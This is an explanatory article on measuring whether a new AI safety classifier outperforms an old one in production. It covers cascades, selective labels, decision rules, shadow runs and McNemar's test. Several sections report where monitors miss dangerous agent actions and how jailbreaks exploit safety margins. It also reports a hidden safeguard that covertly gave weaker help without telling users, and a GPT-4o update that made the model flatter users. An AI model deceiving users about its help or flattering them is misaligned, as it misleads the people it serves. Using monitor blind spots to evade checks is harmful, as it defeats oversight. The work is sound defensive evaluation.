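# Measuring whether a new safety classifier is better once it is in production

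## Why a safety classifier's misses are hard to count

A safety classifier is a model that scores the harmfulness of requests to an AI system, its answers, or its actions as an agent. A high enough score triggers a block, a human review, or a fallback, in which a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's. More than 95% of early sessions ran without a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the current version, Fable 5.2, allow the company to offer it to all users.

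Developers revise safety classifiers often. Anthropic introduced a new one when it redeployed Fable 5 after a suspension, and it changed the biology safeguards in August 2026. Each time, a team has to judge from live traffic whether the new classifier is better than the old one. The team can often tell from its logs within hours whether the new classifier blocks fewer harmless requests, but it may not know for months whether fewer harmful requests are getting through.

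### Thresholds and cascades

The classifier produces a score, and the team chooses the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more harmful material but also blocks more harmless material. Replacing the classifier with a stricter one can also block more harmless material. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier in the redeployed Fable 5 flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

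Teams often set a classifier's threshold by how much they are willing to block. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tuned several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This target doesn't determine how much harmful content a classifier catches, so they had to measure the catch rate separately by paying people to attack the system.

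Running a large classifier over all traffic takes a lot of compute. A cascade reduces this by screening everything with a lightweight first stage and passing only suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate second stage. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activations. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then makes its decision using a weighted combination of the two stages' scores. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there only sends the case to the second.

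However, nothing in the cascade rechecks what the first stage lets through, and the second stage adds misses of its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a cascade that screens a coding agent's actions. Alone, the first stage would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full cascade blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases roughly one in nine of the dangerous actions the first stage had caught.

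### The two-by-two table

The classifier scores each exchange, which is one request together with the system's answer. A written policy determines whether an exchange is harmful, and the classifier either flags it or lets it through. Every exchange therefore falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it is harmful and whether it is flagged.

All the worked examples that follow use an invented service, called the "example service." It handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its old classifier catches 80 of the harmful exchanges and flags about 10,000 (0.10%) of the harmless ones.

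| Old classifier, one day | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 10,000 | 10,080 |
| Let through | 20 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The new classifier catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and flags about 5,000 (0.05%) of the harmless ones. All the basic measures come from these cells.

| Measure | Definition | Old classifier | New classifier |
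|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of exchanges that are truly harmful under the policy | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Recall | Share of harmful exchanges that the classifier flags | 80% | 90% |
| Misses | Harmful exchanges that the classifier lets through | 20 a day | 10 a day |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Precision | Share of flagged exchanges that are truly harmful | 80 / 10,080 = 0.8% | 90 / 5,090 = 1.8% |
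| Flag rate | Share of all exchanges that the classifier flags | 0.1008% | 0.0509% |

Both precisions look very low for classifiers that catch most of the harm, because harmful exchanges are rare. Harmless ones outnumber them by about 100,000 to one, so a false positive rate of one in a thousand produces 125 false positives for every harmful exchange caught.

Accuracy, the share of all exchanges that a classifier gets right, doesn't help either. The old classifier is 99.9% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, met this problem when they audited human labellers at OpenAI. Agreement between labeller and auditor could look arbitrarily high because almost everything was harmless. In their sample of user prompts, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017%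 included hateful content with threats. Those rates are 40 and 17 times the prevalence on the example service, whose prevalence is closer to what one might expect under a narrow policy, such as one on biological weapons.

### Over-blocking shows in the logs

The flag rate has two parts, the correct flags and the false ones:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

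Rearranging gives the distance between the flag rate and the false positive rate:

flag rate − false positive rate = prevalence × (recall − false positive rate)

The flag rate and the false positive rate can never differ by more than the prevalence. On the example service they differ by 0.0008 percentage points for the old classifier, so the team can use the flag rate from its logs as the false positive rate without labelling any exchanges. Developers do this in practice. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define that figure as the share of all queries refused.

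The shortcut of treating the flag rate as the false positive rate fails where harm is more common. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs four of the paper's six authors. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found suicidal thinking or self-harm in six (1%). A judge model (a language model that labels conversations in place of a person) flagged those six and five others. Its flag rate was 1.8%, more than twice its false positive rate of 0.8%.

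Users also complain about over-blocking, whereas a user who gets a harmful answer has no reason to complain about it. During the months of tuning after Fable 5's launch, users reported that harmless requests were triggering the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The improvement was just as easy to quantify. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in the company's testing.

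The flag rate contains almost no information about recall. If the old classifier began to catch 90 harmful exchanges a day instead of 80, and nothing else changed, its daily flags would rise from 10,080 to 10,090. Chance alone moves that total by about 100 from one day to the next, even when traffic is steady. A faulty classifier that caught none of the 100 harmful exchanges and flagged 5,090 harmless ones would have the same flag rate as the new classifier.

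### Looking for misses

Someone therefore has to find the misses and label them. Suppose the team can label 10,000 exchanges a day and draws them at random. That is one exchange in a thousand, so each day's sample will contain on average 0.02 of the old classifier's 20 misses. The team would wait about 50 days to see one miss from the old classifier and about 100 days to see one from the new classifier.

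Nearly every daily sample will contain no misses, whichever classifier is running, and finding none is weak evidence that few occurred. By the rule of three, if a random sample of n cases contains no events, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 labels, that limit is 0.03%, which still allows up to 3,000 misses a day on the example service.

The same 10,000 labels would find far more harmful exchanges if they were used on flagged exchanges. They would cover almost all of the old classifier's flags for a day and turn up about 79 harmful exchanges. Labeling both classifiers' flags would give their precision and show that the new one catches more harmful exchanges a day, 90 against 80. It would not show how many harmful exchanges there are in total. Catches of 80 and 90 are equally consistent with 100 harmful exchanges a day, which would mean recall of 80%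 and 90%, and with 1,000, which would mean 8% and 9%. Better ways of choosing which exchanges to label can make the missed ones much easier to find, but they too start without knowing how many there are.

The Ash audit gives an idea of how much work it takes to count misses, even at a prevalence of 1%. The judge model screened all 20,000 conversations and flagged 800, of which Ash's own safety classifier had detected 456. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thinking or self-harm in 80, which the classifier had missed. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80 anyway, so most of the misses caused no failure that anyone would notice. The full number of misses could be well above 80 if the judge model has low recall, and the evidence on its recall is that it flagged all six cases in the random sample.

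A confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample, using a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For the judge model's recall of six out of six, Stamatis and colleagues give an interval from 54.1% to 100%.

The false alarm probability is the chance that a test will show a difference between two equally good classifiers. Teams set it before the test begins, commonly at 5%.

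Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. The power to detect a difference in recall depends on how many harmful exchanges the sample contains. On the example service, labeling 10,000 random exchanges a day for a month would produce a sample with about three harmful ones.

Published results for the coding-agent cascade show the same imbalance. Anthropic measured its false positive rate on 10,000 real actions and its miss rate on 52 real dangerous ones. The false positive rate was 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The miss rate was 17%, with an interval of about 9% to 30%. Even that interval is valid only if the 52 actions are typical of dangerous actions. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

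### The selective-labels problem

That last difficulty comes from how cases reach the people who label them, so more labels would not fix it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, describes the general problem, using bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. The known outcomes therefore come from people whom judges chose to release, who are not a random sample of all defendants.

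D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered this problem while advising a company that wanted to compare a model with its human loan officers. The company could use repayment records to see who was right when an officer had granted a loan that the model would have refused, but it had no records for loans that the model would have granted and the officer had refused, because those loans were never made.

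A live safety classifier creates the same gap. If the old classifier lets through an exchange that the new one would flag, a reviewer can read the whole answer. If the old classifier blocks the exchange, the answer stops partway or never begins. A reviewer can still read the request and often tell whether it broke the policy, but can't know whether the main model would have refused on its own, answered harmlessly or given real help to an attacker. A fallback leaves an answer on record, but that answer comes from a different model. Agents leave even less to review. If the classifier stops an agent from deleting something, no one learns whether the deletion would have destroyed anything important.

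D'Amour, commenting on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows how large this uncertainty is when one system is live and the team can only run the other over its records. If outcomes are the only evidence, the gap between the best and worst case for the second system is proportional to the share of cases that the live system refused and the second would accept. On the example service, the old classifier flags 10,080 exchanges a day and the new one 5,090, so the old classifier blocks at least 4,990 exchanges a day that the new one would let through. The new classifier's advantage in over-blocking depends on those exchanges, and none of them has an outcome.

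Labels can also be missing for the exchanges that the classifier let through. In medicine, estimates of a test's accuracy can go wrong when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for selected patients. Medical researchers call this closely related problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. A safety team makes the same kind of mistake if its reviewers label only what the old classifier flagged. On the example service, they would find 80 harmful exchanges a day, and the old classifier would appear to have a recall of 100%. If the new classifier catches 90% of harmful exchanges of every kind, it would catch 72 of those 80 and appear to have a recall of 90%. The team would then keep the old classifier, even though it is worse.

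## Defining "better" before the test starts

A team should write a decision rule before the test, stating which results will lead it to release the new classifier and which to keep the old one, because a team that sees its results first can usually find some measure on which the new classifier wins. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule the music service Spotify applies to its A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of a product. They argue that the rule has to cover every possible result. A company cares about how often it releases a bad change or rejects a good one, which depends on how the rule combines the statistical tests as well as on each test's own error rates.

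### What the new classifier is supposed to improve

The rule starts with a claim, and the threshold affects which claims are possible. Suppose the team on the example service could run the new classifier at three thresholds.

| Classifier and threshold | Harmful exchanges caught per day | Harmless exchanges flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 80 | 10,000 |
| New classifier, low threshold | 94 | 10,000 |
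| New classifier, middle threshold | 90 | 5,000 |
| New classifier, high threshold | 80 | 2,000 |

The team can claim higher recall at almost exactly the same flag rate if it uses the low threshold, or fewer false positives at the same recall if it uses the high one. The middle threshold, which matches the earlier worked examples, gives some of both improvements. If the new classifier is smaller or works as a cascade, the team may want to claim only that it gives the same protection and costs less to run.

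A team can also claim that the new classifier reduces severity-weighted harm, which is the total after each miss is weighted by the damage it could do. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Suppose a team adapted this idea by giving minor misses a weight of 1 and serious ones a weight of 10. If one of the old classifier's 20 daily misses were serious, its total would be 29. If three of the new classifier's 10 daily misses were serious, its total would be 37. The new classifier would have higher recall but let through more weighted harm. However, the weighted totals depend heavily on a few serious misses, three against one, so the team would need much more data to compare them reliably than to compare plain counts.

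The team also has to agree on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, and calls these its safety margin. Evaluators could disagree about whether those blocks are errors. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because many jailbreaks unblock only requests within the margin. A new classifier with a narrower margin could therefore look better on ordinary traffic but be easier to jailbreak.

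### Exchange rates

Many changes improve one measure and worsen another. Amazon researchers reported a bypass technique that the classifier Anthropic added when it redeployed Fable 5 blocks in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also produces more false positives on coding requests. The August biology update instead reduced false positives. Anthropic checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no miss rate in its announcement. Judging either change requires knowing how many false blocks are worth accepting to stop one more harmful exchange.

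The team can settle that question in advance by setting an exchange rate, the maximum number of false blocks it will accept for each extra harmful exchange caught. Suppose the rate is 1,000. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 10 more harmful exchanges and adds 3,000 false blocks, or 300 per extra catch, so the team makes that change. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches four more and adds 5,000 false blocks, or 1,250 per extra catch, so the team stays at the middle. With a rate of 2,000, it would have chosen the low threshold.

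The acceptable false positive rate should depend on how bad the harm is. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. The rate should also depend on how much a block affects the user, and falling back to a weaker model usually affects them less than a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks its safeguards diverted to the weaker Opus 4.8. The gap is only a rough guide to how much a fallback lowers performance, since the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

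### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse by more than a stated margin, regardless of the result on the main measure. The usual guardrail metrics for a safety classifier all have weaknesses.

| Guardrail metric | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks per user and per group | Over-blocking concentrated on a few people or one profession | Small groups give noisy rates, and where real harm is common the flag rate overstates false positives |
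| Appeals | Blocks that users think are wrong | Most users never appeal, and some attackers do |
| Retries | Harmless requests that users have to reword | Attackers also reword requests, so better detection can raise the count |
| Abandoned sessions | Blocks that stop people's work | People also leave when they have what they need, and an attacker who gives up is a success |
| Fallbacks to a weaker model | Worse answers | One fallback can affect many later answers |
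| Latency | Delay before users get an answer | An average can hide long delays in the few cases that reach a cascade's second stage |
| Compute cost | A classifier too expensive to run on all traffic | Blocking an exchange saves the cost of answering it, so over-blocking can look efficient |
| Review-queue load | More flags than reviewers can read | The queue also shrinks when the classifier misses more harm |

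The total number of false blocks can look acceptable even when a small group of people gets most of them. On the example service, 5,000 false blocks a day could mean one each for 5,000 people or ten each for 500. False blocks can also be concentrated in one subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when evaluators counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, its overall score dropped only to 74.92%, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

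Fallback and retry counts also depend on how the product works. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, in which case the original request can trigger another fallback. A single false positive can therefore produce several bad answers or several logged fallbacks. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for requests that some of its classifiers block before any output, according to the same page. Users may retry less when blocked requests cost money, so a team should not compare retry rates across categories with different billing.

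A classifier that never flagged anything would pass nearly all of these guardrails, so recall has to be a guardrail if it is not the main measure.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

A superiority test asks whether the data rule out the possibility that the new classifier is no better than the old one. A non-inferiority test asks whether they rule out the possibility that it is worse by at least a stated margin. If the difference is new minus old and a higher value is better, the two tests try to reject different hypotheses:

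superiority: difference ≤ 0

non-inferiority: difference ≤ −margin

The team calculates a lower confidence limit for the difference. The new classifier is superior if the limit is above zero and non-inferior if it is above minus the margin.

This is a stricter standard than finding "no significant difference", which can happen just because the test is too small. Suppose each classifier scores 50 harmful cases, and the old one catches 40 and the new one 38. The difference is far from significant, but the one-sided 95% limit is about −18 percentage points, so the new classifier could be much worse.

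The exchange rate helps set the margin. At the middle threshold, the new classifier makes 5,000 fewer false blocks a day than the old one. At 1,000 false blocks per harmful exchange, that reduction would offset five missed harmful exchanges a day, or five points of recall on the example service. A loss of five points would cancel the benefit, so the margin should be smaller. Suppose the team chooses three points.

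The team doesn't yet know that the new classifier's recall is 90%, so it plans for the less favourable case in which both classifiers catch 80%. To give the new classifier an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level, the team needs about 2,200 harmful cases for each classifier. If the old one then catches 1,760 of its cases (80%) and the new one 1,749 (79.5%), the lower limit is about −2.5 points and the new classifier passes, though it would fail with a margin of two points.

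If the new classifier's recall is 90%, about 155 cases for each classifier would give an 80% chance of showing that it is better. Showing that two classifiers are nearly equal takes far more data than showing a large improvement. Labelling 10,000 randomly chosen exchanges a day would take about 60 years to find 2,200 harmful ones, so the team would have to find its cases another way.

The margin should reflect how much harm the team would accept, even if the available data are too limited to test a margin that narrow. Small losses can add up over successive replacements. If four new classifiers in a row each passed despite losing three points of recall, recall would fall from 80% to 68%. Comparing each new classifier with a fixed earlier one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

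### Testing several metrics at once

Suppose the new classifier leaves six guardrails unchanged, and the team tests each for deterioration at the 5% level. If the guardrails are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the six tests uses a level of about 0.8%. This reduces false alarms but also makes each test less likely to detect a real deterioration.

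Non-inferiority tests have a different problem, since the new classifier has to pass them all. If each has 80% power, the chance that a harmless change passes all six is

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

The two figures are similar only by coincidence. Both problems are usually smaller than these figures suggest, because guardrails are correlated. For example, one false block can cause a fallback, a retry and an appeal.

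Schultzberg and colleagues show that a rule requiring every guardrail to pass needs no correction to the significance level of the guardrail tests. A bad change must pass all of them, so extra tests can't make its release more likely. The team must instead correct the power. For an overall power of 80% with one main measure and six guardrails, it divides the allowed 20% chance of failure by seven and plans each test for about 97% power. In the recall example, this raises the number of cases needed per classifier from 2,200 to about 4,500.

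Experimenters may be tempted to drop the guardrails that need the most data, and Schultzberg and colleagues have seen them leave out metrics for this reason. They point out that if the decision-makers consider those metrics anyway, leaving them out of the decision rule only makes the risks harder to control. For a safety classifier, recall is likely to be the guardrail that needs the most data.

### The rules at Spotify and Airbnb

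Spotify's full rule recommends releasing a change only if it meets four conditions:

1. At least one success metric is significantly better.
2. Every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior.
3. No success, guardrail or other monitored metric is significantly worse.
4. No quality check finds a fault in the experiment, such as a split of users that doesn't match the plan.

The third condition guards against margins that are too generous. With enough data, a change can be significantly worse than the old version and still be within its margin. Spotify's rule would reject such a change.

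Schultzberg and colleagues simulated this rule with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other checks, repeating each setting 100,000 times. When the metrics were mostly independent, a good change passed the uncorrected rule only about a quarter of the time. Correcting only the significance levels raised this to 32%, and correcting the power as well raised it to 86%.

A safety team should be careful about copying the first condition. If the team's success metrics were recall, false positives and compute cost, a new classifier could meet it just by being cheaper to run. Making recall a guardrail as well would at least stop a classifier with much lower recall from qualifying.

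Airbnb's system sends doubtful experiments to people for a decision. InfoQ (2021) describes three guardrails. The first escalates an experiment if a metric falls by more than a threshold t. The second requires enough data to bring the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the result) below a fraction of t, such as 0.8t. The third escalates any statistically significant fall, however small, and is meant for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue. In an example from VWO's *Why Guardrails Matter*, removing the house rules from Airbnb's checkout page increased bookings but lowered guests' review scores, so the guardrail on reviews sent the experiment for discussion.

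The threshold check is much weaker than a non-inferiority test. If the check compares the measured change with t, it will miss a real fall of exactly t half the time, while a non-inferiority test with the same margin would pass such a fall only 5% of the time. The threshold check may be acceptable for bookings, where the company can see a loss later and reverse the change, but it would protect recall poorly.

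### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic faced a trade-off that false positive rates alone could not settle. When Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology classifiers flagged a request, the user saw a notice that a weaker model was answering. A separate safeguard covered requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answered those requests itself but deliberately gave less effective help, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

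Researchers and developers objected within hours of the launch, and Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation of why it originally chose a hidden safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release it quickly "with very few false positives". The company called this the wrong trade-off and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

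A rule based only on recall and false positives could have favoured the hidden version. Guardrails such as appeals and retries would not have helped much, because they depend on users noticing that something has happened. A hidden false positive can also do more harm than a visible one, since the user may rely on a weakened answer instead of looking elsewhere. A team could address this by requiring the classifier to notify users, regardless of any improvement in other metrics.

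Opus 5.5 has a similar classifier with visible fallbacks, and it isn't unusually error-prone. As of September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the three categories with its lowest false positive rates. Anthropic doesn't give the rates, so we can't compare them with those of the hidden version.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A release can pass its tests when none of them measures the relevant harm. This happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, although that was a change to a model rather than a classifier. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

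OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the positive numbers, and it decided to launch based on the numbers. It completed the release on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to reduce the sycophancy, and began a full rollback the next day.

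The A/B test's measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on such ratings, which it believes helped cause the sycophancy. So the test partly measured something the update had trained the model to increase. Satisfaction ratings have a similar weakness for safety classifiers, because users who want harmful help will prefer a classifier that allows it.

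OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative concerns, even when A/B tests look good. A decision rule can allow for this by naming who may stop a release and requiring them to give written reasons.

### A written rule for the example service

The team on the example service might write the following rule:

- **Claim.** At the middle threshold, the new classifier blocks fewer harmless exchanges without a material loss of recall. The main measure is the flag rate, with a superiority test at the 5% level.
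- **Recall.** The new classifier must be non-inferior, with a margin of three points, on about 4,500 harmful cases per classifier.
- **Other guardrails.** False blocks in the worst-affected group, retries, latency, compute cost and review-queue load must each be non-inferior, with a margin set in advance.
- **Fixed requirements.** Every user whose request the classifier blocks must see a notice. Two named reviewers can stop the release if they give written reasons.
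- **Timing.** The team reads the results on a fixed date, because repeated checks raise the false alarm probability unless the test allows for them.
- **Unclear results.** If the recall test is inconclusive, the old classifier stays in place while the team collects more cases.

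## Running the new classifier silently beside the old one

In a shadow run, both classifiers score every live exchange, but only the old one decides what users see. The team logs the new one's verdicts. The recall test in the example service's decision rule needs thousands of harmful cases. Finding them by labelling random traffic would take decades, but a shadow run can answer the same question in a few weeks.

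### How a shadow run works

1. The team sends a copy of each exchange to the new classifier, with the same conversation history and instructions that the old one receives.
2. Both classifiers score the exchange, and the old one's verdict takes effect as usual.
3. The team logs both scores, both verdicts and the version of each classifier.
4. The team sets the new classifier's threshold.
5. The team sorts the exchanges by which classifier flagged them, then labels the ones that could affect the comparison.

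Some classifiers need more than a copy of the text. The first-stage probe of Cunningham and colleagues, for example, uses the main model's internal activations, which are normally thrown away after use. A team testing a probe has to score each answer while the model is writing it, or run the text through the main model again later.

Logging scores as well as verdicts lets the team try several thresholds on the same traffic. The team should choose the threshold using one period and compare the two classifiers on a later one, because a threshold that looks best on one week's traffic will usually do a little worse the next week. To claim higher recall at the same flag rate, the team also has to match the classifiers' flag rates.

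The two classifiers' refusal rates have to be matched on the service's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues tuned systems to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but in production one of them refused 0.073% of queries and another refused 0.038%. Each production figure comes from that system's first week in use, so changes in traffic may explain part of the gap.

### Why pairing beats splitting users

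The team could instead split users at random, give each half a different classifier and compare how many harmful exchanges each one catches. On the example service, each half would contain about 50 harmful exchanges a day, of which the old classifier would catch about 40 and the new one about 45. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about nine through chance, nearly twice the real difference of five. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level, the team would need about 27 days of data and reviewers would have to label about 200,000 flagged exchanges, compared with about two days and 18,000 labels for a shadow run.

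Most of the noise in the split comes from which harmful exchanges land in each half by chance. In a shadow run, both classifiers run on the same exchanges, so each exchange is its own control. Harmful exchanges that both classifiers catch cancel out in the comparison, and only those that one catches and the other misses add noise.

Splitting can also give a wrong answer that more data won't correct. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof explain in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (2021) that detections in two separate groups show which medical test has the higher recall only if the disease is equally common in both. In their example, a cervical-cancer screening trial, some women took their own samples and others went to a provider. More women dropped out of the provider group, and those who left may have been at higher risk.

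Attackers could unbalance a split in the same way. Suppose each half starts with 50 harmful exchanges and both classifiers have a recall of 80%. Some attackers in the new classifier's half notice a change and open new accounts, which moves 10 of the harmful exchanges to the other half. The old classifier would then catch 48 of 60 harmful exchanges and the new one 32 of 40, although they are equally good.

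### The disagreement set

The disagreement set contains the exchanges that one classifier flags and the other doesn't. One day's shadow run on the example service might look like this:

| Verdicts | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 75 | 3,000 | 3,075 |
| Only the new classifier flags | 15 | 2,000 | 2,015 |
| Only the old classifier flags | 5 | 7,000 | 7,005 |
| Neither flags | 5 | 9,987,900 | 9,987,905 |

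Before any labelling, the team knows only the totals. Call the four harmful counts a, b, c and d, from top to bottom. The new classifier catches a + b harmful exchanges and the old one catches a + c, so the difference is

(a + b) − (a + c) = b − c

The team can find b and c by labelling the disagreement set, which has 2,015 + 7,005 = 9,020 exchanges, or reduce the work by labelling a random sample to estimate them. Here, the new classifier catches b − c = 15 − 5 = 10 more harmful exchanges a day than the old one. Because both classifiers saw the same harmful exchanges, the new one must also miss 10 fewer, even though the team doesn't know how many either one misses.

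The ratio of the two recalls is

[(a + b) / (a + b + c + d)] ÷ [(a + c) / (a + b + c + d)] = (a + b) / (a + c)

The total number of harmful exchanges cancels out, which removes d from the ratio. The ratio still depends on a, so the team also has to label the 3,075 exchanges that both classifiers flagged, or a sample of them. That makes at most 12,095 labels, about 0.12% of the day's traffic. The ratio is 90/80 = 1.125, so the new classifier catches 12.5% more harmful exchanges than the old one.

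Van de Ven and colleagues credit this kind of estimate to Schatzkin and colleagues, who worked on medical screening. Screening poses a similar problem because the procedure that confirms a disease is often too invasive and expensive to use on people who test negative.

The same cancellation works for a score that combines both kinds of error, as *Using Relative Statistics and Approximate Disease Prevalence to Compare Screening Tests* (2016) shows for a measure of expected utility. If one extra catch is worth 1,000 false blocks, the new classifier's 10 extra catches a day are worth 10,000. It also makes 5,000 fewer false blocks, so the net gain is equivalent to avoiding 15,000 false blocks a day. The team could also weight the 20 harmful exchanges on which the classifiers disagree by severity. Exchanges that both classifiers catch or both miss add nothing to the difference, however serious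 they are.

Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, derive a confidence interval for the number of extra false positives per extra true positive, which a team can compare with its exchange rate. They warn that the ratio applies only to the population sampled, because it depends on prevalence. On the example service, moving the new classifier from its high threshold to its middle one adds 300 false blocks per extra catch. If harmful traffic halved, the same change would add about 600 per extra catch.

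### McNemar's test

A difference of 15 against 5 could still be luck. McNemar's test checks this by treating each harmful disagreement as a coin toss. If the two classifiers had equal recall, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The exact version of the test calculates the chance that 20 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5, in either direction:

p = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 + 15,504) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.04

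The numbers in brackets count the ways to get each number of heads from zero to five. The result is just below the usual 5% level after a single day.

The team can't count on a significant result from one day's labels, since 15 and 5 are averages and an actual day might bring 13 and 7. The chance of getting one is roughly 60% with one day's labels and about 90% with two days'. Estimating the size of the improvement precisely takes longer. After one day, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of recalls runs from about 1.01 to 1.25. After a week at the same rates, it would run from about 1.08 to 1.17.

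The same labels can be used for the recall test in the decision rule. If the old classifier's recall is 80%, a margin of three points corresponds to a ratio of new recall to old recall of 77/80, or about 0.96. Suppose the classifiers have equal recall and each catches 10 harmful exchanges a day that the other misses. About two weeks of shadow traffic would then give an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is above 0.96, and about four weeks would give the 97% chance that the rule requires. The team can also set the margin as a ratio, so that it doesn't have to assume a value for the old classifier's recall.

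McNemar's test assumes that the disagreements are independent, but attacks often aren't, because one person may send the same jailbreak many times. Suppose the 15 exchanges that only the new classifier caught came from four accounts, and the 5 that only the old one caught came from three. The comparison by account is then 4 against 3, which is no evidence of a difference. A team should group near-identical attacks before running the test.

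### Absolute recall stays unknown

The labels set an upper bound on each classifier's recall. Together, the two classifiers caught 95 different harmful exchanges, so the old one's recall is at most 80/95 (84%) and the new one's is at most 90/95 (95%). The labels still don't set a useful lower bound, because both classifiers could have missed any number of other harmful exchanges.

Capture-recapture methods, which ecologists use to count animals, can estimate the shared misses if the team is willing to make extra assumptions. Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, apply the idea to screening programmes that know the disease status only of people who test positive. The simplest version assumes that the two tests make independent errors. On the example service, it would estimate the total number of harmful exchanges as

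90 × 80 / 75 = 96

That gives an estimate of one shared miss, when there are really five. The estimate is too low because some attacks are hard for both classifiers, and it will usually be further off when the classifiers are alike. In tests on jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two fine-tuned language models were more closely correlated than those of a language model and a probe. A retrained version of the old classifier will probably share many of its misses, so this method would make both look better than they are.

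### The flag rates of Constitutional Classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which they compared with 0.38% for the original system (*Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic called the change an 87% drop, but the 0.05% and 0.38% figures measure different things.

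| | Original system, 0.38% | New system, 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Increase in refusals over the same model without classifiers | Share of all queries flagged |
| Unit | Conversation | Query |
| Sample | 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | A month of live traffic |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Model protected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

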